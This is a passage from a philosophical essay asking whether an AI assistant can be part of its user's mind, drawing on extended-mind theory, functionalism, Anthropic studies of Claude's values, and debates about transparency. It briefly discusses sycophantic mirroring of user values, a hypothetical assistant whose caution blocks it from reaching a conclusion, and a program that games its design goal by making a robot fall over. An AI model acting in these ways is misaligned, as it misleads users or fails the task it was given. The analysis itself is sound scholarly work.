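The neuroscientist Max Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker think that much of this talk is confused. In a book reviewed in *Naming Our Concerns about Neuroscience* (Schaal, 2005), they accuse neuroscientists of a "mereological fallacy" (mereology is the theory of parts and wholes), the mistake of applying psychological concepts to the brain when they only make sense for a whole animal. On their view, Inga recognises her friend and nothing in her head does, much as Inga goes for a walk and her legs don't. No experiment could settle this, because the complaint is about what words mean. In *Reply to Professor Dennett and Professor Searle* (2006), Bennett and Hacker say they aim to clarify the concepts that scientists use, not to offer a rival theory.

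According to Figdor, Dennett replied that he attributes to the parts only a much-diluted version of what the whole person has. Her own reply, which concedes less, is that scientists already use the same mathematical models for whole animals and for their parts. In 1981, for example, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto published a model of learning that involves anticipating and predicting, and proposed it for both animals and groups of neurons. Twenty years later, other researchers used it to simulate actual patterns of neural activity. Figdor concludes that we should find out whether a part predicts anything by checking whether the model fits it, rather than by consulting the dictionary. She accepts that a good fit doesn't guarantee that "predict" means exactly the same for parts as for whole animals.

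Dennett's diluted sense is enough for the question about AI, because a part of a brain can be goal-directed without wanting anything. Bennett and Hacker's charge also does little to help someone who wants to exclude AI from the mind because it has goals. By their standard, an AI assistant would have no goals either, because it isn't an animal.

### Minds made of minds

Unlike the dim homunculi in these theories, an assistant that can write a briefing on bus fares may still seem too much like a mind itself to be part of someone else's.

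Block's *Troubles with Functionalism* contains the most famous thought experiment supporting this suspicion. Block imagines a body like yours whose head contains a crowd of little men instead of a brain. Each man follows one rule. For example, if the card on the wall reads G and light 17 comes on, one man presses button 191 and changes the card to M. Together, the men produce the same outputs and changes of state as you would for every input. Block then replaces them with the population of China, about a billion people when he wrote. They communicate by two-way radio and control an artificial body for an hour, while satellites display the letter in place of the card. According to functionalism, the whole system should have whatever mental states you have. Block doubts that it has any, and especially that it feels anything.

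Sayan (1987), in *A Closer Look at the Chinese Nation Argument*, reports a reply by Paul and Patricia Churchland, who calculate that it would take at least 10 to the power of 30,000,000 homunculi to represent the complexity of a mind. A billion is far fewer, and nobody can picture a crowd of the right size well enough to have reliable intuitions about it. The reply weakens the intuition but not the principle, since Block says he needs only that such a system is possible in theory.

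A functionalist who shares Block's suspicion could forbid such cases, as Putnam had already done in *The Nature of Mental States*. He proposed that pain is a functional state of a whole organism, and added that no organism capable of pain divides into parts that each have the kind of organisation that makes pain possible. He says this rule is meant to stop a swarm of bees from counting as a single thing in pain.

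Block argues that no version of the ban on sentient parts works. If it excludes anything with a sentient part, it implies that a pregnant woman can't feel pain. Against a version that covers only sentient parts crucial to the organisation of the whole, he imagines a distant region of the universe inhabited by people smaller than our electrons. They build spaceships about the size of our elementary particles and fly them in fleets that behave exactly like carbon and oxygen. You settle there without knowing this, eat the plants and breathe the air, and after a few years your body consists mostly of these crewed ships. Block thinks you would feel and think just as before, and it is hard to disagree. He concludes that what matters is how the mentality of the parts contributes to the functioning of the whole, not how much of it there is.

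The nation of China is not a close match for Mara's case. Block doubts that a billion people would add up to a mind, but Mara already has a mind without her assistant. Putnam's ban, even if it held, would not apply to her either, because her capacity for pain doesn't depend on her assistant.

Schwitzgebel defends something close to Block's doubtful conclusion. *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious* (Schwitzgebel, 2015) addresses materialists, who hold that minds are wholly physical. It argues that they should accept that rabbits are conscious, because rabbits are biologically so similar to us. They should also accept that aliens who behave much as we do but have very different bodies are conscious, because refusing would be mere prejudice in favour of Earth. Some possible aliens have bodies in scattered pieces, and if that doesn't rule out consciousness, a group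 of people may be conscious too. In *Is the United States Phenomenally Conscious?*, Schwitzgebel (2016) treats the United States as a concrete thing with people among its parts. He argues that it meets every plausible materialist test for consciousness because it monitors itself, processes information in complex ways and pursues goals.

In *How a Materialist Can Deny That the United States is Probably Conscious* (2015), the philosopher François Kammerer offered materialists a principle meant to rule out consciousness in groups like the United States. Schwitzgebel replies that the principle may not exclude real groups, that it makes a group's consciousness depend oddly on details inside its members, and that it looks ad hoc. Putnam's ban can also be criticized as ad hoc.

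Many readers will doubt the argument's premises because they imply that the United States has a mind, and those readers may be right. If the argument succeeds, 300 million people with their own aims are already parts of something with a mind, but that mind is the country's. By the same reasoning, Mara and her assistant would form a joint mind, as a couple might. It wouldn't follow that the assistant had become part of Mara's own mind.

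### What an assistant lacks

The theories of Minsky and Ainslie, and to a lesser extent Lycan's, answer the objection that a thing with goals can't be part of a mind. They don't show that every goal-directed thing that interacts closely with a person becomes part of her, since Adams and Aizawa's warning about close connections also applies to things with goals. Most of the parts in these theories also developed together, live and die with one body, and are simpler than the person they belong to. A language model may differ on all three counts, since it is trained in a data centre, serves millions of other users, and knows more law and chemistry than Mara does.

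A shared history seems to matter least. Otto acquired his notebook late in life, so anyone who agrees with Clark and Chalmers that it is part of his mind can't exclude an assistant just for arriving late. Cuda (1985) makes a similar point about brains by imagining expert homunculi who take over the neurons' work one at a time, each doing just what its predecessor did. It would be hard to name the moment at which the patient stopped being conscious. Growing up together does make parts fit each other. Lycan's librarian can read the analyser's code, and a librarian from another head might not be able to. But people can also acquire this fit by practice or by design.

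Reading is a clear case of thinking, even though humans did not evolve to read. This is a problem for anyone who would exclude an AI assistant from the mind because it has no evolved function. They could appeal to Lycan, for whom a mental capacity has the function that natural selection gave it, but the same argument would exclude reading.

A shared fate is more important, though perhaps to whether a part is safe to rely on rather than whether it is a part at all. Ainslie's warfare stays limited because the interests have a common future. The wish to drink and the wish to stay sober would both lose by ruining the drinker. If Mara loses her job because of the briefing, the assistant loses nothing and answers the next user as usual. It therefore lacks one of the things that keep the parts of a person from harming her, which is a good reason to watch it. But it could still be a part of her.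 A tumour lives and dies with the body and still works against it, while Otto's notebook would survive his death undamaged and the crews in Block's spaceships could presumably fly home.

That leaves simplicity, which homuncular functionalism requires of the mind's parts. *Why Must Homunculi Be So Stupid?* (Sober 1982) explains why. If surgeons opened someone's head and found clever little men handling the input from his senses and the output to his muscles, this would explain very well how he avoids walking into walls. It would not explain what seeing is, because the little men see too. Sober compares them to a gut parasite with its own digestive powers, which can help explain why its host digested lunch but not what digestion is. So homunculi have to be stupid when we want to know what a mental capacity consists in. With Mara's assistant, we want to know whether it does some of her thinking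 rather than what thinking is, and a clever component can do some of her thinking as well as a stupid one. Lycan's librarian could be a genius without making Inga any worse at recognizing her friend, provided the librarian only compared codes.

Block's spaceships are evidence on all of this, because their crews join a person who already exists, lead lives of their own and are no simpler than the person they make up. But the evidence is limited because, as Block makes clear, the crews change only your microphysics, and no psychologist or brain scientist could detect any difference in you. The crews are parts of your body, and your thinking happens at a much higher level. An assistant that suggests an argument intervenes in the thinking itself, so we have to ask what role it plays.

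Whether the assistant is part of Mara's mind depends more on how they divide the work than on the assistant's age, fate or cleverness. Lycan requires that a homunculus not just duplicate the ability it helps explain, and a version of this rule survives Sober's criticism. A part of Mara's thinking has to contribute to a process that also draws on the rest of her mind. When the assistant finds a passage and she compares it with what she knows about rural buses, it does a small job within thinking that is mostly hers, even if it could have done much more. If it writes the whole briefing and she only puts her name on it, it is much more like Fodor's little man with the rulebook, and she does hardly any thinking that it could be part of.

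## Do an AI's own trained goals keep it out of the user's mind?

Even if Mara does most of the thinking for her briefing, she did not decide how her assistant does its share. Its developers did much of that in training, and many people would say this settles the question. Their argument has three steps:

1. A person's aims govern every part of her mind.
2. Trained dispositions, which the user did not set, partly govern what an assistant does.
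3. So the assistant is not part of the user's mind.

The conclusion follows only if the first step means that Mara's aims completely govern each part of her mind. If some influence is enough, the assistant meets the requirement, because what she types affects what it does.

### Cravings and habits

A craving can work against a person's aims and still be part of her mind, like the wish to drink in Ainslie's example. One could reply that the craving does serve an aim, since having a drink is also one of her aims. But if every urge counts as an aim, the first step becomes trivial and can't help us determine what can be part of a mind.

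Habits are a harder case for that reply, because a habit may serve nothing the person wants. Mara sets out for the supermarket on a Saturday and finds herself on the road to her office, though she has not even a weak wish to be there. The habit did grow out of journeys she chose to make, so a defender of the first step might require only that a part's tendencies come from the person's own past choices. That is still too strict, because parts of her mind can have other origins. Her first language and her fear of dogs don't come from her choices, and her caution about money, which is also part of her mind, may come from parents who had firm ideas about how she should turn out.

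A difference in control remains. A person can resist a craving, and Mara's habit will fade if she practises another route, but she can't retrain the assistant. The difference is real but a matter of degree, because some phobias survive years of effort, and an assistant will change much of its default behaviour if its user asks.

Sharing a person's aims isn't necessary for being part of her mind, and it isn't sufficient either. A colleague might want exactly what Mara wants for rural buses. That would make her an ally, but we wouldn't call her part of Mara's mind just for that. The argument's first step probably seems plausible because we take shared aims as a sign of who is in control.

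### What assistants are disposed to do

The second step is partly a factual claim, because it requires tendencies that persist from one user to the next. Developers try to create such tendencies. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, for example, describes in detail the values and behaviour that the company intends for its Claude models, though the models may behave differently in real conversations.

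Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) studied this at Anthropic in *Values in the Wild*. They took a random sample of 700,000 Claude conversations from one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 in which Claude had to make a judgement rather than mainly report facts. A Claude model then labelled the values in each reply and how Claude responded to the user's values. A "value" was any consideration about what is good or desirable that seemed to shape the answer.

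Claude supported the user's values in 42.7% of these conversations, strongly in 28.2% and mildly in 14.5%. It acknowledged them neutrally in 9.6%, reframed them in 6.6% and resisted them in 5.4%. The remaining conversations contained no clear values. Excluding those, Claude supported the user's values about two-thirds of the time and resisted them about one time in twelve. Strong resistance came mostly when people wanted harmful or explicit material, so a policy analyst would rarely encounter it. Reframing was more common in conversations about mental health and relationships, where a user might stress self-improvement and Claude would answer with emotional validation.

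Huang and colleagues also counted how often Claude expressed the same value as the user. It did so in 20.1% of the supportive conversations in which the user expressed a value, but in only 1.2% of those with strong resistance. They leave open whether this mirroring is a suitable response or sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user even when that makes it less accurate. The readiness to mirror is itself a trained disposition, although it can make an assistant seem to have no leanings of its own. Mara did not choose this disposition, and it could harm her briefing more than open disagreement would.

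The study covers one company's models in one week, and it used a Claude model to label Claude conversations. Human reviewers agreed with the model's value labels 98.8% of the time, but the labels describe patterns in replies, and Huang and colleagues make no claim about what causes those patterns inside the model.

If the dispositions come from training, models with different training should differ even when users ask for the same things. Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages*, published in July 2026, compares three later models in 309,815 conversations across 20 languages. The researchers reduced the values to four scales, one of which runs from deference to caution, and adjusted for the task, the topic and the values users expressed. On average, Opus 4.7 leaned towards caution by 0.24 standard deviations and Sonnet 4.6 towards deference by 0.14. If the scores roughly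 follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen conversation with Opus 4.7 would be more cautious than one with Sonnet 4.6 about six times in ten. The difference is small, but few users will have known about it when they picked a model.

Anthropic didn't deliberately choose all of it either. Claude's replies expressed more warmth in Hindi and more rigour in Russian, so two people who ask about the same business plan in those languages may get different impressions of it. Anthropic does not yet know what in the training data causes this. The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian* points out that the study's four scales capture only about 15% of the variation that remains after the adjustments, and that Sonnet 4.6, one of the three models under study, assigned the labels. The results also fit Anthropic's own earlier descriptions of its models, but The Decoder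 rightly doesn't count this as independent confirmation.

Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, provide evidence that points the other way. They asked five models, including Sonnet 4.6, to choose between pairs of countries on questions such as which has better vibes or is more democratic. They varied only the job, which was to write a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script, or just to answer the question. They then compared every pair of jobs for each model and question, and the models' choices differed significantly in 37% of the 300 comparisons. Sonnet 4.6's choices changed most often, differing in 33 of its 60 comparisons, while the smallest model's differed in 15.

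In a second test, the models weighed outcomes against each other, such as lives in one region against lives in another. The broad order of their priorities stayed the same from job to job, but the rates at which they traded one outcome for another shifted by a median factor of 2.47. Trhlik and colleagues conclude that a model has a family of stances, each tied to a context, rather than one fixed set of preferences.

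This makes it misleading to speak of "the AI's own goals" as though an assistant pursued one agenda everywhere. But the shifts were systematic. Compared with their own averages, all five models moved towards the Global South (roughly, poorer countries) when writing for a video blog and towards the Global North when answering the bare question. These tendencies vary with the task, but users did not set them. They may even be harder for Mara to deal with, because she can't learn her assistant's leanings once and allow for them in every task. The second step of the argument therefore holds in a weaker form, in which the assistant has many local tendencies rather than a rival set of aims.

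### The task and the manner

Mara decides she wants to know how other countries pay for little-used bus routes, and she gives the assistant the task of finding out. Training largely determines how the assistant does this, affecting which sources it treats as good, how cautiously it words its findings and when it stops looking.

Oliveira (2025), in *Rethinking Human-AI interactions through the maintainability*, fears that an AI system closely coupled to a person would endanger her goals by serving its own interpretation of her wishes. One of the paper's examples is an experiment by David Ha, in which a program had to get a simulated two-legged robot from one point to another and could redesign its body. The program made the robot so tall that it could cover the distance by falling over. Oliveira also recalls a 1960 warning by the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who expected disastrous results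 from coupling two "essentially foreign" agencies in pursuit of a common purpose.

The example supports a narrower claim, because the program had no goal beyond the one Ha gave it and only its means were a surprise. People's own minds surprise them in this way too. If Mara tries to think of a bus scheme that failed, she may remember the one that was on the news rather than a typical one. She didn't choose to remember that way, but she is still the one remembering. Likewise, searching her notes in a way she didn't choose may not stop an assistant from being part of her mind.

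The distinction between task and manner has limits, because the manner in which an assistant works can stop it from doing the task. Suppose the evidence clearly favours scrapping fare caps, but the assistant's caution turns every draft conclusion into a call for more research. The assistant has then failed at its task, which was to reach a conclusion. A timid analyst could fail in the same way without any software. In both cases, the key is whether the rest of her thinking detects and corrects the tendency. When she uses the assistant, that depends on how they interact.

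### Otto's helper

One way to study the interaction is to ask who starts it. In *ChatGPT, extended*, Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025) raise what they call the agency problem, which concerns cases where the one whose mind is supposed to extend into an outside resource isn't the one who calls on the resource. They discuss an unusual case of this kind, asking whether a language model's mind, or at least its computing, extends into a database, not whether a user's mind extends into a model.

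The model is part of Digital Andy, a system that answers questions about Andy Clark's philosophy. Smart and colleagues divided 58 of Clark's publications into passages and stored them in an online database. An app retrieves passages for each question, much as an assistant's memory software does, and one of OpenAI's GPT models writes the answer. The model is in roughly Otto's position, and the database is its notebook. But Otto opens his notebook because he wants to go to the museum, whereas the model passively receives whatever the app has looked up. Since the process begins and ends with the app, one could just as well call the model an extension of the app. Smart and colleagues tentatively conclude that Digital Andy is not an extended system.

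They also consider a version of Otto's story in which a helper called George retrieves information for him. If George responds to Otto's requests, or watches Otto and anticipates what he needs to know, they think we could perhaps still say that Otto believes the museum is on 53rd Street. The belief would still explain and predict what Otto does, and George would be part of the network that supports it. A real George would have aims of his own, and their reasoning is compatible with that as long as his help tracks Otto's needs.

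Smart and colleagues say in a note that they don't all agree about how much the agency problem matters, and that the paper gives the lead author's view. There is good reason to doubt that it matters much, since people don't deliberately start most of what happens in their minds. A worry or a tune that comes to mind unprompted is still theirs. The problem also depends on how the system is designed. Smart and colleagues accept that it doesn't arise in newer systems, where the model itself triggers a search when it is likely to answer badly without one.

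In Mara's case, she takes the place of Otto or the model. In (a), she herself decides to call up her notes on fare caps. In (b), sentences appear that she didn't request, which puts her closer to Digital Andy. In *The Intercepted Self*, Schiller, Signorelli and Stamatiou expect this to happen more as assistants learn to anticipate what a user is about to do and do it first. To the objection that human personal assistants have always worked this way, they reply that a human assistant has her own position in life, while an AI assistant exists only in relation to its user's situation. If so, the AI might fill George's role better than George does. But the evidence on trained dispositions suggests that the AI brings more dispositions of its own to the job than this reply allows.

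### A loop or a double

The philosopher Orestis Palermos proposes the stricter condition that a person and an outside thing form one thinking system only if each continuously influences the other. Clark and Chalmers's Scrabble player seems to meet this condition, since each new arrangement of the tiles prompts her next move. Smart and colleagues note that extended processes tend to run in loops like this.

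Palermos's condition does not mention goals. An assistant with strong trained tendencies can meet it, provided that what Mara writes changes what the assistant suggests and its suggestions change what she writes. This mutual influence is present in use (b) when it goes well, but absent for an hour in use (c). Otto's notebook may not meet the condition either. The notebook changes what Otto does, but on most days he only reads it, which leaves it unchanged. Anyone who uses the condition to exclude (c) therefore has to accept that it may also exclude the original example, or explain why writing in the notebook now and then is continuous enough.

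Robert Clowes, who co-wrote the paper on Digital Andy, has asked whether a digital assistant is an "exoself" or a "doppelganger". Taken literally, an exoself is an outer layer of the person, and a doppelganger is someone who resembles her and acts in her place. One could try to decide between them by how closely the assistant resembles its user. Schiller and colleagues cite a definition on which AI assistants should act in line with the user's expectations, and infer that the user should recognise an assistant's actions as ones she could have taken herself.

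But an assistant's resemblance to its user is a poor guide to whether it is part of her mind. Suppose Mara's assistant answers her email overnight, perfectly imitating her style and opinions, and she never looks at what it sent. The assistant is an excellent double, but its decisions are no more hers than a twin's would be. An assistant that writes nothing like her could be closer to an exoself if she directed it sentence by sentence. As with the like-minded colleague, this suggests that training an assistant to share its user's aims would not by itself make it part of her mind.

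### Four questions for Mara

The word "govern" in the original argument covers several things that can come apart. We can separate them by asking who starts the process, who can stop it, whose purpose explains the result, and who prevails if the user and the assistant conflict. Mara's three uses give different answers:

| | (a) Finding her notes | (b) Suggesting sentences | (c) Researching for an hour |
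|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts it? | Mara | The assistant, once she has switched suggestions on | Mara starts the job, the assistant each step |
| Who can stop it? | Mara | Mara, by typing on | Mara, if she looks in |
| Whose purpose explains the result? | Mostly Mara's | Mara's for the subject, perhaps training for the slant | Mara's for the subject, training for much of the selection |
| Who prevails in a conflict? | Mara, who can open the notes herself | Mara, if she notices the conflict | The assistant during the hour, Mara afterwards |

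The hardest of these to judge is whose purpose explains a result. One method is to imagine how the result would have changed if Mara had wanted to defend fare caps rather than assess them, and then how it would have changed if she had kept her purpose but used another model. If the first change would make a large difference and the second a small one, her purpose explains most of the result. Anthropic found small average differences between its models, which suggests that her purpose will often explain more than the choice of model. But averages are weak evidence about a single sentence in (b), where a slight lean towards caution may decide between "should" and "could".

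In (a), every answer favours Mara except the one about the standards the assistant uses to rank her notes. But she has never seen the standards her own memory uses to rank things either. So if (a) fails to extend her mind, the assistant's trained dispositions are not the reason.

In (b) Mara has the power to stop and to prevail, but she has to use it. Oliveira proposes adding "maintainability" to Clark's shorter list of conditions. The person must remain able to judge whether a system still deserves her reliance, and to end the coupling if it doesn't. Otherwise a system that passed the test once could keep its place whatever it did later. This is a sensible rule for relying on AI safely, but it is less convincing as a condition for being part of a mind, because nobody can decide to uncouple from her own memory when it becomes unreliable. Still, a suggestion that Mara reads and could reject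 enters her thinking differently from one she accepts by reflex. If she accepts everything on a busy morning, the briefing's slant may come from the AI's training, even though she could in principle have overruled it at every sentence.

Use (c) leaves the most to the assistant, and the amount it can do in one go is growing. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures this with the 50% time horizon, which is the time a skilled human needs for tasks that the system completes successfully half the time. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* put Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, though a later correction lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. By May, METR estimated at least 16 hours, or two working days, for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything longer.

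A horizon of 16 hours indicates how many decisions the assistant may make between one instruction from Mara and the next. In a job that would take her two days, it settles hundreds of small matters that she would otherwise have settled herself, and its training could affect the result through any of them without her noticing. The horizon doesn't measure whether the system has aims of its own. Nor does it measure how long the system runs, since software may finish in far less time than a person would need, or how long a user can safely leave it alone, since it fails half the time on tasks of that length.

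That is a good reason to think (c) does not extend her mind, but it depends on the lack of contact rather than the origin of the assistant's goals. A human researcher who shared all of Mara's aims and went away for two days would also be outside her mind. If Mara instead watched the assistant work and redirected it every few minutes, (c) would come to resemble (b), even though the assistant's training would be the same.

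## Does hidden processing keep an AI out of the user's mind?

When critics complain that AI isn't transparent, they usually mean that people can't see how it reaches its results. Philosophers who write about tools use the word in nearly the opposite sense, calling a tool transparent when its user has stopped noticing it. Both senses matter to whether an assistant can be part of Mara's mind. Some philosophers think a tool has to go unnoticed before it can be part of a mind, but processing that nobody can inspect seems like a reason to exclude the tool.

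### Unnoticed and uninspectable

The philosophers' sense of transparency is phenomenal transparency, which a tool has when its practised user stops noticing it. The standard examples come from Martin Heidegger and Maurice Merleau-Ponty. A skilled carpenter thinks about the table she is building, not the hammer in her hand, and a blind person accustomed to her cane feels the pavement at its tip rather than the handle against her palm. Wheeler (2018), in *The reappearing tool*, adds a device called North Sense, which attaches to the wearer's chest with piercings and vibrates when she faces magnetic north. A member of the company that developed it reported that after several weeks he sometimes didn't feel the vibrations, although the device was working. This is one person's report about his own company's product, but it is plausible, since people also stop noticing their watches.

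The critics' complaint is about epistemic opacity, where someone doesn't know every step that bears on whether a result is right. The usual definition, from Humphreys (2009), *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, is relative to a person and a time, so a process can be opaque to Mara but not to an engineer. Although one relevant step that she doesn't know is enough to make the process opaque to her, Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, considers the definition too narrow to capture everything that makes computer simulations opaque.

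Language models are opaque in Humphreys's sense to both their builders and their users. The Crooked Timber blog post *On Humphreys opacity reverse engineering and social externalities of LLMs* (2026) notes that neither group can follow in real time the steps that lead to a model's output.

A device can have either property without the other. Mara may understand every part of her old bicycle and still be unable to think about anything else when the chain slips. Her assistant's suggestions in use (b) are the reverse case. After a few weeks she notices only the sentence she is writing and not the program, though she has no idea how the program picks the words.

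Andrada, Clowes and Smart, in *Varieties of Transparency*, describe the difference as one between seeing through a device and seeing into it. They divide seeing into a device further, according to what people want to see:

- its information, such as its algorithms and training data
- its material side, such as the energy it uses and the labour that went into it
- the changes it makes in its users, as when people who rely on satellite navigation find their way differently without it

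Only the first is close to what Humphreys meant, because an assistant's electricity consumption is irrelevant to whether it is right about fare caps. The third is easy to overlook. If a year of accepting suggestions has changed how Mara argues, she could not learn that from a complete description of the software.

Edgerank, the algorithm Facebook used to select posts, is their example of a system that was hard to inspect but that people hardly noticed as they read their friends' news. But Andrada and colleagues don't think designers always have to sacrifice one kind of transparency for the other. A navigation app can explain its choice of route before the driver sets off and avoid distracting her while she drives. Mara's assistant could similarly make its suggestions quietly while she writes and show her afterwards which sentences came from it, though she still wouldn't know why it had suggested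 them.

### The case for making tools noticeable again

Wheeler worries about smart devices that people neither notice nor understand. He starts from an experiment by Christian Szegedy and colleagues on a neural network that could tell pictures of cars from other pictures. When they altered some of the car pictures too slightly for people to notice, the network no longer classified them as cars. Developers can add such pictures to the training data, but Wheeler expects the network to still misclassify other altered pictures. He concludes that these networks sometimes categorize the world differently from their users.

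In a later paper, *Between Transparency and Intrusion in Smart Machines*, Wheeler imagines a supermarket trolley with a display in its handle. A network has learned to sort food by how healthy it is, and the display shows its classification as a colour. A shopper used to the display simply reaches for whatever gets the right colour. Where the network's classification differs from her own, she follows the network's without noticing the difference. At worst she buys some unhealthy food, but Wheeler is thinking of devices that classify people.

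Szegedy and colleagues made their pictures to fool the network, so the experiment shows that such gaps exist but not how often a shopper would run into one. The leanings that Anthropic and Trhlik's team measured are better evidence in Mara's case, because they appeared in everyday kinds of writing and conversation.

Heersmink, de Rooij and colleagues, in *A phenomenology and epistemology of large language models*, apply the worry to chatbots, using ChatGPT and Google's Bard as they were in 2023. The simple interface and easy-to-read answers encouraged trust, while the hidden data and processing left users with little basis for adjusting it. Heersmink and colleagues also say that people can experience a chatbot as a "quasi-other", a thing that seems to talk back. This fits rather badly with phenomenal transparency, since a person who feels that someone is answering her still notices the apparent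 speaker, even though she stops noticing the text box. The combination that worries Wheeler is therefore clearer in (b), where the assistant's words appear in the middle of Mara's own paragraph.

The extended mind thesis makes the worry worse. If the trolley is part of the shopper's mind, its classifications are hers, and a software update could give her a prejudice. Wheeler suggests that the classifications would be among her unconscious beliefs, and that other people could judge her for acting on them as they would for any others.

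Wheeler proposes that designers should sometimes make smart devices noticeable again, without having them interrupt people all the time. He illustrates this middle course by contrasting Muzak with ordinary music. The Muzak corporation piped music into workplaces to keep employees working at a steady pace, and the music was meant to be heard but not listened to. Wheeler would like smart devices to be more like ordinary music, which attracts attention even when nothing has gone wrong. His other model is the road sign. A driver can read a sign to a castle without driving any worse, and once she has read it, she can judge that the castle can't possibly be down that road.

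Wheeler cites a study by Vaiva Kalnikaitė and colleagues as evidence that designers can achieve this. The study tested a gadget that clips onto a shopping trolley. When a shopper scanned a product, a row of lights showed how far it had travelled and whether it was organic, and a small face showed how her choices compared with other people's. Shoppers said the gadget was intuitive and didn't disturb them, although it slowed them down. When the face was neutral or unhappy, they checked more alternatives. Wheeler takes the slower pace as a sign that the gadget was open to critical assessment. But nothing in his account of the study suggests that the shoppers questioned the gadget as well as the groceries, as they would need to if it relied on a network that misclassified products.

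The proposal also has a drawback. Wheeler assumes, without defending the claim, that a tool can be part of a mind only while it is phenomenally transparent. If so, designing a device to be noticed means keeping it outside the mind, as what this report calls scaffolding. He accepts this for smart devices that classify things in their own way, but leaves open the possibility that simpler tools might still become parts of us.

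Suppose Mara's software starts showing suggested sentences in blue until she confirms them. Wheeler's starting point implies that if the blue keeps drawing her attention to the assistant, the assistant is no longer part of her mind. Turning the colour off could make it part of her mind again, even though the program, and perhaps every sentence of the briefing, would be the same.

### Does a part of the mind have to go unnoticed?

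One reason to think so comes from Clark's reply to the objection that Otto believes only that the address is in his notebook. Clark replied that Otto consults the notebook automatically, much as Inga consults her memory. If Otto had to stop and consider the notebook as an object, it would be more natural to say that he has a belief about a notebook. Carter, Clark and Palermos, in a passage that Wheeler quotes, say that people use the best mind-extending tools without consciously scrutinizing them first.

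Smart, Andrada and Clowes (2022) disagree. In *Phenomenal transparency and the extended mind*, they argue that going unnoticed is neither necessary nor sufficient for being part of a mind. We can tell that a piston is part of a car's engine without asking how anything feels to anyone. If the dispute is about which components make up the machinery of a person's thinking, we should be able to settle it the same way.

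They then imagine an Otto who behaves exactly like the original but has no experiences. His notebook entry would explain his walk to 53rd Street just as well, so it is hard to see why noticing the notebook should matter. Clark and Chalmers had themselves dismissed a difference of this kind in 1998. Otto sees a page when he retrieves the address and Inga doesn't, and they asked why that should affect whether he has the belief.

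Defenders of the requirement can point out that when a tool breaks, people notice it and it also stops being part of what they are doing. Smart and colleagues accept this but deny that the tool stops being part of the activity because people notice it. If a pen breaks halfway through a long multiplication, it drops out of the calculation because it no longer writes, which is also why the person looks at it.

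Naeem, in *Phenomenal transparency and the boundary of cognition*, defends the requirement by making it more precise. A thing meets it if a person doesn't have to attend to that thing in order to use it, even if she is aware of it for some other reason. Naeem's example is a scientist who watches a scan of her own brain on a monitor. She is attending to her brain, but she is also thinking with it as effortlessly as ever, and she would think no differently if the scan showed somebody else's brain. If she uses the monitor to learn to suppress her alpha waves, a type of brain activity, she is working on her brain through properties she sees on a screen, and that process is no longer transparent. The rest of her thinking still is, so her brain remains part of her mind. Naeem thinks we should ask about each process separately, since the same object can be involved in several.

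This deals with cases in which someone merely looks at part of her own mind. Tetris is a harder case because players stare at the falling shapes. Naeem replies that players must attend to a shape to slot it into place, but may not need to when they rotate it to find out whether it would fit, and that they seem unaware of rotating shapes for this purpose. Naeem admits that only further experiments could support this reading.

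Naeem defends the refined requirement by arguing that it marks the boundary between a person and the world. Some blind people use a device that turns a camera's picture into a pattern of touch on the skin. A beginner feels the pattern and works out that there must be a chair ahead. With practice, she just perceives the chair. By then the device has changed from an object in the world into part of what she perceives with.

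That describes well how the boundary seems to the user, but the actual boundary of her mind may be somewhere else. Clark has written that experience is "no more than a clue" here, which seems right, because people can be wrong about what their thinking depends on. A person might stop noticing a device that does very little for her, or remain uncomfortably aware of one that does a great deal.

If Naeem is right, Wheeler's proposal has less of a drawback than he thought. Mara can see that a sentence is blue and still take in its meaning without thinking about the software, just as the scientist can look at her brain while thinking with it. But Naeem's requirement would exclude another common way of using assistants. When Mara rewords a request three times because she has learned that the assistant finds better sources if she mentions a country by name, she is attending to the tool and using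 what she knows about it. By Naeem's standard, that process is not part of her thinking, however quickly the answer comes. If Smart and colleagues are right, where she directs her attention makes no difference by itself, so the blue text is not a drawback at all. On either view, designers can make an assistant's contributions visible without automatically excluding it from the user's mind.

### Nobody can inspect her own brain

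Epistemic opacity may still seem a better reason to exclude an AI assistant from the user's mind. Mara can't follow how the assistant gets from her question to an answer, and one might think her own thinking should be open to her in a way that this process isn't.

But Inga's memory isn't open to her. If someone asks how she got from "Where is the museum?" to "53rd Street", she can only say that she remembered. She doesn't know how her brain searched, what else it might have brought up, or whether an advertisement has altered the memory since she formed it. All of this bears on whether the address is right, so her memory is opaque to her by Humphreys's definition. A rule that excluded opaque processes from the mind would therefore exclude Inga's memory, which is the standard example of something in it. Wheeler similarly points out that the brain does much of its categorising and reasoning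 without our awareness. According to an earlier post on Crooked Timber (2026), we can often track a brain process's inputs and outputs without having access to the process itself.

Inga's memory is already part of her mind, although neither she nor neuroscientists can follow every step by which she remembers an address. This would not change if neuroscientists could one day follow them all. Likewise, Mara's assistant would not become part of her mind if an engineer worked out what every number in the model did. So it doesn't help to answer that brains are opaque only for now, or only to their owners.

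It could also matter whether someone is hiding the process. Nobody is keeping the workings of Inga's memory from her, whereas Heersmink and colleagues complain that OpenAI and Google did not say exactly what text they had trained their systems on. That complaint is fair, and it gives Mara a reason to want disclosure. But if a surgeon knew something about Inga's memory and refused to tell her, the memory would still be hers.

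### Confidence and a track record

The comparison with the brain leaves out the other ways people manage a memory they can't inspect. Memories usually come with a feeling of certainty or doubt. Inga can be sure of the street but vague about the opening hours, in which case she looks the hours up. She has also used the same memory all her life, and has probably learned from its successes and failures that she is good at places and bad at birthdays.

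These signals are far from perfect, since people are sometimes certain of things that never happened. But they let Inga rely on her memory selectively without knowing how it works. An equally opaque assistant would need to give Mara a way to rely on it selectively too.

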